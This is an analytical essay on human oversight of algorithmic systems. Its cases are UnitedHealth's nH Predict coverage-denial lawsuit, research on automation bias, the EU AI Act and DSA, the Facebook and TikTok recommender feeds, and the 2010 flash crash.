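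According to UnitedHealth Group's February memorandum, about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, follow patients through their stays. They may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether care is necessary, she refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians. According to the company, the medical director reviews the patient's records against Medicare's criteria "without relying on nH Predict", while coordinators use the tool to plan discharges and to help choose the dates on which they will review a case.

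This design is better than requiring a person to sign everything, because it puts the scarce physicians where a mistake would hurt a patient most. But the date of the review also matters. If the tool projects 17 days, a coordinator may schedule a review for day 15, when a patient who needs 25 days is still far from ready but may look stable on paper. The physician then makes a real decision, but makes it early because of the prediction. UnitedHealth says that coordinators set the dates by their own clinical judgment. How much they do so depends on what happens to those who often depart from the projection, which the two sides dispute.

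### Where "90% error rate" comes from

The plaintiffs allege "upon information and belief" that more than 90% of the denials patients challenge are reversed. Lawyers use that phrase for something they think is true but cannot yet prove, and UnitedHealth denies the allegation. News reports and social media posts often describe the figure as nH Predict's error rate, but it covers only the denials that patients challenged. The plaintiffs' figure for the share of people who appeal, 0.2%, comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance.

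*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) is by Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry. He reports that in 2023 all Medicare Advantage insurers together denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation, which is approval before care begins. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded.

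Appeals overturned about 10% of all denials (0.12 × 0.8) and upheld about 2%, and nobody re-examined the other 88%. If every appeal was decided correctly, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 10% to 98%. It is probably well below the 80% overturned on appeal, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but frail patients may give up on strong cases.

The share of denials that were wrong, even if it were known, would correspond to only one row of Amsterdam's table, the share of flags that were wrong. It would not be the tool's error rate, because it leaves out every patient the insurer continued to cover. The plaintiffs' own stories also don't fit the 90% figure well, though people who win every appeal have less reason to sue. Of the first five patients described in the complaint, only Kell and one other won any formal appeal, and Kell lost her next one.

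### What the court has decided so far

As of September 2026, no court had found that nH Predict denied anyone care. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two surviving contract claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the court does not have to decide whether the tool's predictions are accurate.

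UnitedHealth wanted to limit the evidence to that narrow question. On 9 March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota largely sided with the plaintiffs in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). It granted their requests at least partly in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial*. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a law firm's summary, lists documents analysing nH Predict, some records going back to January 2017, and the performance reviews and pay of coordinators and medical directors among the material the company must hand over. The reviews and pay records could settle whether staff were penalised for disagreeing with the tool.

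The court wanted the older records because a Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The rise is suspicious, but it does not prove that the tool caused it. UnitedHealth handed the reviews to naviHealth in the same month that it started using nH Predict, so stricter reviewers could have produced the same increase. The company says it does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation or long-term hospitals. If denials rose just as steeply there, the tool would be a less likely cause.

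The case is moving slowly. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action, which would let them represent other members, and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may slip. *Minute Entry* (Elkins, 2026) records that at a hearing on 1 September, the magistrate judge moved a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October and told both sides to propose new dates for other steps. She also let UnitedHealth amend its answer to add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally stops courts from awarding damages that would undo prices approved by a regulator. By then, estates had replaced three patients who were still suing in their own names in April 2024.

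### Tracking and tracing

Whether a physician signed the denial is a question about procedure. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, is a philosophical paper prompted largely by the debate over autonomous weapons. It sets two conditions for human control that go beyond procedure.

Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about the situation. Frank Perry, another plaintiff, left a nursing facility in December 2023 before his therapists had worked with him on stairs. According to the complaint, he could not climb the steps to his apartment and had to stay in a hotel. Whether the system met the tracking condition depends on whether the stairs could have changed the date he left. If a coordinator who heard about them was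 free to give him another week, the tool and the staff together responded to a fact that mattered. If a target made that too hard for her, they did not, even if many people had looked at his file.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system who understands what it can do and how it may affect people, and who recognises that others may justly hold them responsible for its effects. A medical director who never sees the predictions may not know how they influence which patients reach her and on which day, even though she seems the natural candidate because she signs the denials. Someone else at the company would then have to understand that influence and answer for it. Otherwise, she may be blamed for a bad arrangement simply because she was nearest to the denial.

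On this theory, a human reviewer at the end is neither enough for control nor always necessary. A thermostat tracks its owner's reasons without anyone approving each change of temperature. A weakness of the theory is that it does not settle whose reasons are relevant. An insurer wants to stop paying for unnecessary days, and Medicare's rules allow it to try. A system could track that aim very closely without taking the stairs into account. The word "moral" in the condition is meant to exclude this, but it gives a judge or an engineer no way to decide how much weight each aim should get.

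### What happens when people check algorithms

Tracking through a reviewer works only if she can tell good outputs from bad ones. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some forbade decisions made without human involvement, others insisted that officials keep their discretion, and others required the involvement to be "meaningful". Green found little evidence that people could do what these policies expected. He also argued that the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look safe to adopt. He proposed that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all, and then show by experiment that the planned oversight works.

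Part of his evidence comes from experiments with Yiling Chen. In one, published in 2019, 554 people recruited online each read descriptions of 25 criminal defendants and estimated the risk that they would fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. Some also saw an algorithm's risk score. The score improved their estimates, but they still did worse than the score alone, and they could not judge how accurate the score or their own estimates were. When the score was higher than people would have estimated without it, it raised their estimates about 26% more if the defendant was black than if he was white.

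A larger experiment in 2021, with 2,140 people, looked at decisions as well as estimates. Seeing a risk score made participants more sensitive to risk when they decided whether to detain a defendant, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In a second task, on government loans for home improvements, seeing a score made them more cautious and reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. An algorithm can change what a reviewer cares about as well as what she believes. A coordinator who sees a projected discharge date on every file may come to see each extra day as a deviation, even if nobody has set her a target. But the participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions, so experienced judges or nurses might behave differently.

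Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison is demanding, since the same combinations did clearly better than people alone.

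Adding an AI tended to help when people alone were better than the AI, but adding people tended to hurt when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In another on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. People who know the subject can apparently tell when to ignore the AI's advice. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

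Newer studies suggest that professionals, too, follow flawed advice from algorithms. In a 2025 report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring and lending decisions with an AI's advice. The professionals were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one that did not. A person placed in Amsterdam's process to catch bias could well have followed the biased advice.

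Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases along with advice from a chatbot. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI, which included checking its output. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. The trial was small, and doctors would normally see serious errors in fewer than half their cases. But rare errors might be even harder to catch, because reviewers stop expecting them.

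Reviewers may also lose the skill that makes them useful. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The clinics did not assign patients at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. If the effect is real, a hospital that relies on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes gradually weakens that safeguard by using the AI.

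### When a reviewer adds errors

Simple arithmetic explains how a conscientious reviewer can make things worse. Suppose an algorithm decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A human reviewer checks them all and corrects 30 of the errors. She also overrides 5% of the 900 correct outputs, which adds 45 new errors:

100 − 30 + 45 = 115

She was right about 95% of the correct outputs, and the total still rose, because there were nine times as many correct outputs for her to spoil as errors for her to fix. In general, if e is the algorithm's error rate, c the share of its errors that she corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides, the error rate after her review is

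e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

She reduces errors only if c/w is greater than (1 − e)/e. Here the ratio has to exceed 9, and hers is 30/5, or 6. She would help if she overrode fewer than 3.3% of the correct outputs or corrected more than 45% of the errors. She would also help if the algorithm were worse. With 300 errors in 1,000 cases, she would correct 90 and add 35, leaving 245. As an algorithm improves, its reviewers have to be more selective to avoid adding more errors than they correct.

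Workload is often the easiest thing to change. At 12 minutes a case, checking all 1,000 takes 200 hours. Suppose the organisation can pick out 200 doubtful cases that contain 70 of the errors, perhaps because the patient's own doctor disagrees with the prediction. In the same 200 hours, the reviewer can now spend an hour on each. If the extra time lets her correct 60% of the errors she sees, she fixes 42, but she also adds about 7 by wrongly overriding 5% of the 130 correct outputs. The total number of errors falls to about 65. This includes 30 that she never reviews, so the result depends on how well the organisation picks the doubtful cases.

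Extra time helps a reviewer little if she sees only what the algorithm saw. If the algorithm already uses the patient's age and diagnosis, she needs other information, such as the therapist's notes or a phone call in which the patient's daughter mentions that the home has stairs. She also needs to learn what happened to the patients she sent home, or she can't tell which of her overrides were mistakes. An employer can speed up this learning by adding test cases with known answers, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. Test cases also let the employer measure c and w instead of guessing them.

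Incentives are harder to judge from the totals. If her manager criticised every override, the reviewer might correct only the 3 most blatant errors and approve everything else. The total would then be 97, better than the 115 she produced with her own careful but imperfect judgment, but patients would have almost no protection from the algorithm. A manager who wanted a low total could therefore get one by discouraging disagreement with the algorithm. Rewarding reviewers for overrides that later prove right, and not penalising the number of overrides, would avoid this.

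The totals also don't reflect how much harm each error does. If the 30 corrections kept frail people from going home too soon, and the 45 new errors gave others a few unnecessary days of care, most patients would prefer 115 errors to 100, but the insurer, which pays for those days, might not. UnitedHealth's rule that coordinators may approve care but not deny it fits the patients' preference, although the alleged 1% target, if it existed, worked against it.

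### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

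Article 26 separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The high-risk list covers systems for credit scoring, for pricing and risk assessment in health insurance, and for public authorities' decisions about who gets essential benefits, including healthcare. The list would probably cover a European authority's use of a tool like nH Predict to cut off care.

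These provisions come closer to giving the reviewer real power than a rule that only requires a human to be involved. Punishing staff for disagreeing with a prediction would be hard to reconcile with giving them "authority". But the Act sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch, and the doctors in Qazi's trial followed an AI's mistakes even though they had learned to check its output. Requiring evidence that the oversight works, as Green does, would be a stricter test.

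In 2026 the EU also amended the Act to delay these duties, largely because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. The amendment was in a different part of the Digital Omnibus package from the one that would rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. For systems on the high-risk list, such as those for credit and benefits, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

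## Facebook and TikTok: feeds that learn from their users' reactions

Social media companies can't promise, as UnitedHealth did, that people will make the decisions, because they could never employ enough people to approve every post for every user. Instead, they use recommender systems, algorithms that choose and order what each user sees. These systems learn from what people watch, like and comment on, so users influence their own feeds, mostly without meaning to.

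A company can know every setting of its recommender system and still fail to foresee what a change will do, because the change alters how people behave and the system then learns from that behaviour. Facebook ran into this problem after it rewrote its ranking formula in 2018. In November 2026 the European Commission accused TikTok of failing to deal with a similar problem.

### How a feed ranks posts

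Users of Twitter, now called X, write about 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. A recommender system narrows down the posts in stages. It first removes clearly illegal posts, then quickly and roughly selects candidates, such as recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts that similar people liked. Many systems keep a few hundred or a few thousand candidates.

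A slower model then predicts how likely the user is to react to each candidate in various ways. In April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of reaction, including replying to a post and lingering on it for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, describe. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest scores first:

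score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

The model learns the probabilities (p) from past behaviour, but people at the company choose the weights (w). Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied one of China's largest short-video apps and report in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that its weights depend on the company's business goals.

Changing one weight can reverse the order of posts in a feed. In this invented example, a like is worth 1 point and a comment 30. The last two columns give each post's score when an angry reaction is worth 5 points and when it is worth nothing.

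| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of an angry reaction | Chance of a comment | Score, anger worth 5 | Score, anger worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin's wedding photo | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| News of a road closure | 10% | 6% | 2% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| A rant about immigration | 5% | 20% | 1.5% | 1.50 | 0.50 |

When the weight is 5, the rant scores (1 × 0.05) + (5 × 0.20) + (30 × 0.015) = 1.50 and comes first, while the wedding photo comes last. When the weight is 0, the order reverses. The posts and the user are the same in both cases, and she cannot know that anyone changed the weight.

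### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In late 2017 Facebook's users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the company quickly decided to rank posts by a new measure, "meaningful social interactions". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in January 2018 that the change would favour personal connections. Much of what the public knows about the formula comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked in 2021.

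*What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* quotes Facebook's weights from the Wall Street Journal. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or a message earned 30. Facebook multiplied these points by factors that depended on how the people involved knew each other. Nieman Lab (2021) explains that Facebook valued an emoji above a like because it showed the post had affected someone more strongly.

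Facebook's formula counted how much people reacted, and a comment calling someone an idiot could earn as many points as one congratulating a parent on a new baby. Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about this in 2018. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reports that his example was a list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, with many commenters arguing about race. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals, meanwhile, had trouble reaching readers.

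*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) quotes a Facebook employee's warning that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague answered, "It's possible." In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

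Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction, which limited the spread of posts that drew it, and eventually cut the weight to zero, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. Surveys had also shown that people disliked seeing angry reactions on their own posts. Another weight had multiplied the scores of live videos by up to 600, and the company capped it at 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Both changes were easy to make once the company had decided on them. But angry users can also write comments, which could still raise a post's rank after the angry reaction stopped counting.

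According to Canal Meio, Facebook spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had done significant research and tested several versions before launch. He said the aim was still to favour posts that inspire interactions between family and friends, and that the company continually refined the formula. That may all be true, but while a test before launch can measure how people react to existing posts under a new formula, it can't easily predict what publishers and politicians will write once they have worked out what the formula rewards.

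### The loop between users and the system

Publishers adapt over months, but a single user's feed can change much faster. Suppose an app shows a woman 100 videos a day, ten of them about loneliness. She watches 60% of the videos about loneliness to the end and 40% of the others. Each night the app sets the next day's share of loneliness videos equal to their share of everything she finished. If s is today's share, tomorrow's is

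0.6s / (0.6s + 0.4(1 − s))

The ratio of loneliness videos to other videos therefore grows by half every day. They make up 10% of her feed at the start, 46% after five days and 86% after ten. Her taste has not changed. She has always been somewhat more likely to finish a video about loneliness, so the app shows her more of them, then counts the extra views as further evidence of her interest. An engineer who looked only at her viewing record on day ten would think she cared about little else. The loop is usually slower in practice, because real systems mix in other topics and real people get bored.

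Luo and colleagues document how such a loop defeated the company's plan. The company behind the Chinese app wanted to look responsible about late-night use, so 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a week in spring 2022, the company added a small bonus to these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. Each user's bonus ended once one of the videos appeared in their feed.

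The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The reminders raised late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for several weeks afterwards. Luo and colleagues argue that the system had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they wanted. It could not learn this from their behaviour, because people can't respond to videos they never see. The reminders gave them a chance to respond, and the system used their responses to predict that they would like more celebrity videos.

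The company's logs support this account, since celebrity entertainment took up more of the feed afterwards, although the experiment does not isolate each step. The company owned the system, had access to all its data and wanted less late-night use, but it got more. It discovered this only because it had kept a comparison group. For systems like this, running careful experiments may be a better way to control the result than trying to predict it from the formula. But the company still has to decide what to do with the result, and it earns money from the time people spend on the app.

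A loop can also work against what people say they value. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American X users about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and had a language model identify the values expressed in the posts available to those users. The posts from accounts people followed matched their own values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm favoured when choosing among those posts correlated at −0.15 with the users' own.

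Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People often reply to posts they object to, and X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who argues with a post may therefore see more posts like it and argue with those too. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers recorded only 961 reactions from 149 people and did not vary the weights. In a repeat of the study, the algorithm's choices slightly matched Republicans' values but still clashed with Democrats'.

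### Experiments on divisive posts

In a study published in 2025, Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking favoured hostility. In February 2023 they collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest posts from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the posts without knowing which ones the algorithm had chosen. The algorithm's posts expressed more anger than the newest posts (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Users liked the algorithm's posts slightly better overall, but they liked its political posts less than the political posts among the newest.

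It is harder to show that such posts change people. Most of the experiments measure affective polarisation, which is how much people dislike supporters of the other party. Participants rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

The first large experiments on changing feeds found no detectable effect on polarisation. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to change the feeds of users who had agreed to take part. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced some users' usual ranked feed with a chronological one. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political and untrustworthy content on both. Neither their political attitudes nor their polarisation changed detectably. Other teams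 removed reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded sources, and also found no effect on polarisation. In *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, Garcia (2023) wrote that the results show the limits of changing feeds to depolarise people.

A chronological feed changes everything at once, with both good and bad effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested a narrower change in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024). In the summer of 2024, 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension that let the researchers rearrange their feeds without the company's help. For a week, a language model identified posts that expressed contempt for opponents or for democratic rules, and the extension moved these posts down in some users' feeds or added more of them to others'.

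People who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than a comparison group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. The estimates are imprecise, and the first could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The extension also changed how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but that effect was gone by the final survey.

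*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) ran a longer test, with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months. Five alternative rankings promoted content such as constructive posts or news from reliable sources. Together they narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees. Use of Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and use of X rose by 0.32, so a company can make its feed less divisive without losing much use. But people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and measures of well-being did not change. The test used a browser extension that could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so the true effect may be larger.

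In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among about 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Polarisation did not change. Among some 3,760 people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on any of these opinions.

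The second group was three times as large, so a shortage of participants does not explain the difference. Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching it off. If so, the Meta experiments may have found nothing because they removed the algorithm after it had taken effect. It would also mean that stopping a recommender system does not undo what it has done. However, the people who changed their views may not be typical, because they had been using the chronological feed, while three quarters of users kept the default.

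The studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they tested different changes on different platforms. Together, they make it likely that hostile posts make people a little more hostile and that simply turning off the ranking is a poor remedy. Their results differ more on how much harm the ranking does overall. All these experiments altered the feeds of a small share of users, while everyone else kept writing posts suited to the old ranking. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a whole network and found that chronological feeds consistently made the debate less segregated, an effect that surveys of individuals would miss. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but only the companies can test it on a whole real network.

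### What the Digital Services Act demands

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), passed in 2022, puts its strictest duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these companies must assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to elections, children and mental health, and how their recommender systems contribute to them. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, which can include changing the algorithm.

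The companies must also pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors have a right to access the company's data and premises, but the company chooses them. The quality of an audit also depends on how much the auditor can see, as New York's experience with hiring software shows. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data to study the same risks. A company may ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but the regulator decides.

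The Act requires platforms to explain to users the main criteria behind their recommendations. The largest platforms must also offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling, which is the use of personal data to infer what someone is like.

This approach suits systems whose effects nobody can foresee. The Act requires a company to look for harm, do something about it and let others check, but doesn't tell it how many points to give a comment. The weak point is that it's hard to decide when a company has looked hard enough, and the Commission's dispute with TikTok is largely about that.

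### The Commission's findings on TikTok

The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and announced three sets of preliminary findings in 2026. In February it objected to features that it considers addictive, such as endless scrolling and autoplay. In July it objected to public accounts for minors. TikTok could recommend videos from these accounts to strangers if the account holder was 16 or 17.

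The November findings concern the ranking itself. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. This can harm people when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission calls this the "rabbit hole effect". It preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed the risk or done enough to reduce it.

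Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials deliberately looked at videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. One video about what a slim woman eats in a day is harmless to most people, but hundreds in a row may not be. The Commission says that TikTok's methods for mixing in other topics are ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while.

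The invented feed about loneliness shows how this could happen. If tapping "not interested" halves the ratio of loneliness videos to others but leaves the nightly rule in place, the ratio recovers in less than two days. A lasting remedy would have to change what the system learns from. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as how long they watch.

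Milli and colleagues tried something similar by re-sorting the posts in people's Twitter feeds by which ones they said they wanted. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, though it was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, so a platform with millions might do better. Mental health is a harder problem, because a teenager preoccupied with her weight may sincerely ask for more videos about dieting.

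Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) reports that TikTok has rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate". Particle.news' *EU Finds TikTok’s Addictive Design Likely Breaches Digital Services Act* reports that the company called the February findings completely false. TikTok can now examine the evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. If the Commission's final decision goes against TikTok, it could fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

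Outsiders can't yet judge who is right. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. That is fewer than it sounds, because a typical user of the Chinese app in Luo's study receives about 400 a day, or 20,000 in 50 days. But the Commission also has TikTok's internal documents and data, and says it had enough information without seeing the exact algorithm. It keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. This is sensible, but it means the public has to trust the regulator as well as the company about the algorithm.

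The Commission does not have to prove that TikTok made any particular person ill, because the alleged breach is a failure to assess and reduce a risk. The field experiments on politics provide little evidence about that risk, because they involved American adults on other platforms and did not test how hundreds of sad videos affect a vulnerable teenager.

Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2022 after TikTok had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Martin writes that, according to Bloomberg's report on an internal TikTok review, Nasca was in a control group of about 10% of users from whom TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. This does not prove that the feed caused his death. A company needs a comparison group to learn whether a safeguard works, as the sleep reminders showed, but it could leave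 children out or make the group much smaller, and end the test as soon as the answer is clear.

In September 2026, the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms from relying only on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule.

### Who may steer public attention

Even if a company could show that its feed harmed nobody, it would still be deciding, by setting a few dozen weights, what hundreds of millions of people talk about. The philosopher John Danaher popularised the word "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part in public decisions and understand them. In a 2016 article, he argued that such a system could lack legitimacy even if its decisions were good, because citizens are entitled to procedures they can follow and contest. They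 might object to rule by experts who were usually right for the same reason.

Danaher was writing about public decisions, but consent also matters for the feeds of private companies, even though these companies don't pass laws. In Piccardi's experiment, an extension altered many participants' X feeds for a week, yet 74% of participants said they had not noticed it affecting their experience of the site. People who can't tell that someone has changed their feed have not meaningfully agreed to the change. They can leave the site, but they would also leave behind the friends and customers they have there. Newspaper editors have also always steered public attention without asking their readers' consent, but their readers all see the same front page and can argue about it, whereas a user of X can't see what her neighbour's feed contains.

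One possible remedy is to let users adjust the ranking, so that someone who prefers wedding photos to rants could set the weight of anger to zero. König (2022), in *Challenges in enabling user control over algorithm‑based services*, doubts that this is as liberating as it sounds. To configure a feed, people have to understand what the settings do and translate their values into numbers, which means examining themselves in the way the platform already does. König also cites research in which controls that did nothing may still have made users more satisfied. A company could use such controls to avoid giving people real ones.

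Few people change their settings. X offered a chronological feed in 2023, but 76% of the participants in Gauthier's study were using the algorithmic one, which was the default. They may have preferred it or never thought about it. Either way, the company that sets the default chooses the feed for most people, and user controls alone would leave it with most of its power.

Governments could set the defaults instead, but they have their own reasons to steer attention, and unlike even a badly run company, a government has a police force and no competitors. China's 2022 rules require recommender systems to promote "mainstream" values. They also give users the right to switch off personalised recommendations, so a law can protect people from a company while making the company serve the state. A government that set the weights could rank its critics' posts so low that few people saw them, without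 banning any, and the critics would find this very hard to prove.

The DSA avoids this danger by regulating how companies deal with risk and leaving the ranking to them, but the separation is not perfect. When officials say that a platform shows people too many lawful videos about sadness, they are judging lawful speech, and a less scrupulous government could use the same power against videos about unemployment. Rules that apply whatever the subject are probably the safest, because a government could not easily use them to favour its own supporters. Examples include a limit on how narrow a feed may become and a ban on using watch time to select videos for children.

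Users could also choose who ranks the posts they see. Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of three platforms from outside, so another company, a newspaper or a charity could in principle offer its own ranking of Facebook's posts. Most people would probably still keep the default. But a parent could pick a different ranking for a child without understanding any weights, and the platforms would have to compete with organizations that do not earn money from the time the child spends scrolling.

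## The 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital: trading faster than people can react

Trading algorithms react to one another in thousandths of a second, so people have much less time to notice a problem than they do with a social media feed, which changes over days as it learns from its users. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 5% in five minutes and recovered within half an hour, although no news explained either movement. On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital traded billions of dollars' worth of shares by mistake in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

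People wrote the rules these programs followed, and each firm could read its own, so the opacity of learned models played little part in either case. Speed was enough to keep Knight's engineers from reacting in time, and on 6 May several simple rules also interacted.

### The large sale and the five-second pause

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, published a joint staff report on the crash on 30 September 2010. Its account begins with Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company that wanted protection against falling share prices. At 2:32 p.m. the company started to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, so its seller gains if the index falls.

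The company left the selling to an algorithm. According to the report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the algorithm was set to aim to sell the equivalent of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Heavy trading usually means that there are plenty of buyers, but much of the trading that afternoon came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within moments and avoid holding much for long. They bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, and the selling algorithm counted all of these trades as volume. In 14 seconds near the end of the fall, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but together added only about 200 to their holdings.

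Meanwhile the real buyers were disappearing. That morning, orders to buy about 100,000 contracts had been waiting in the market. At the low point, there were orders for about 1,000, according to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official who worked on the report. Waddell & Reed finished its sale in about 20 minutes. Its earlier sale of the same size, in which people and algorithms had also considered price and time, had taken more than five hours.

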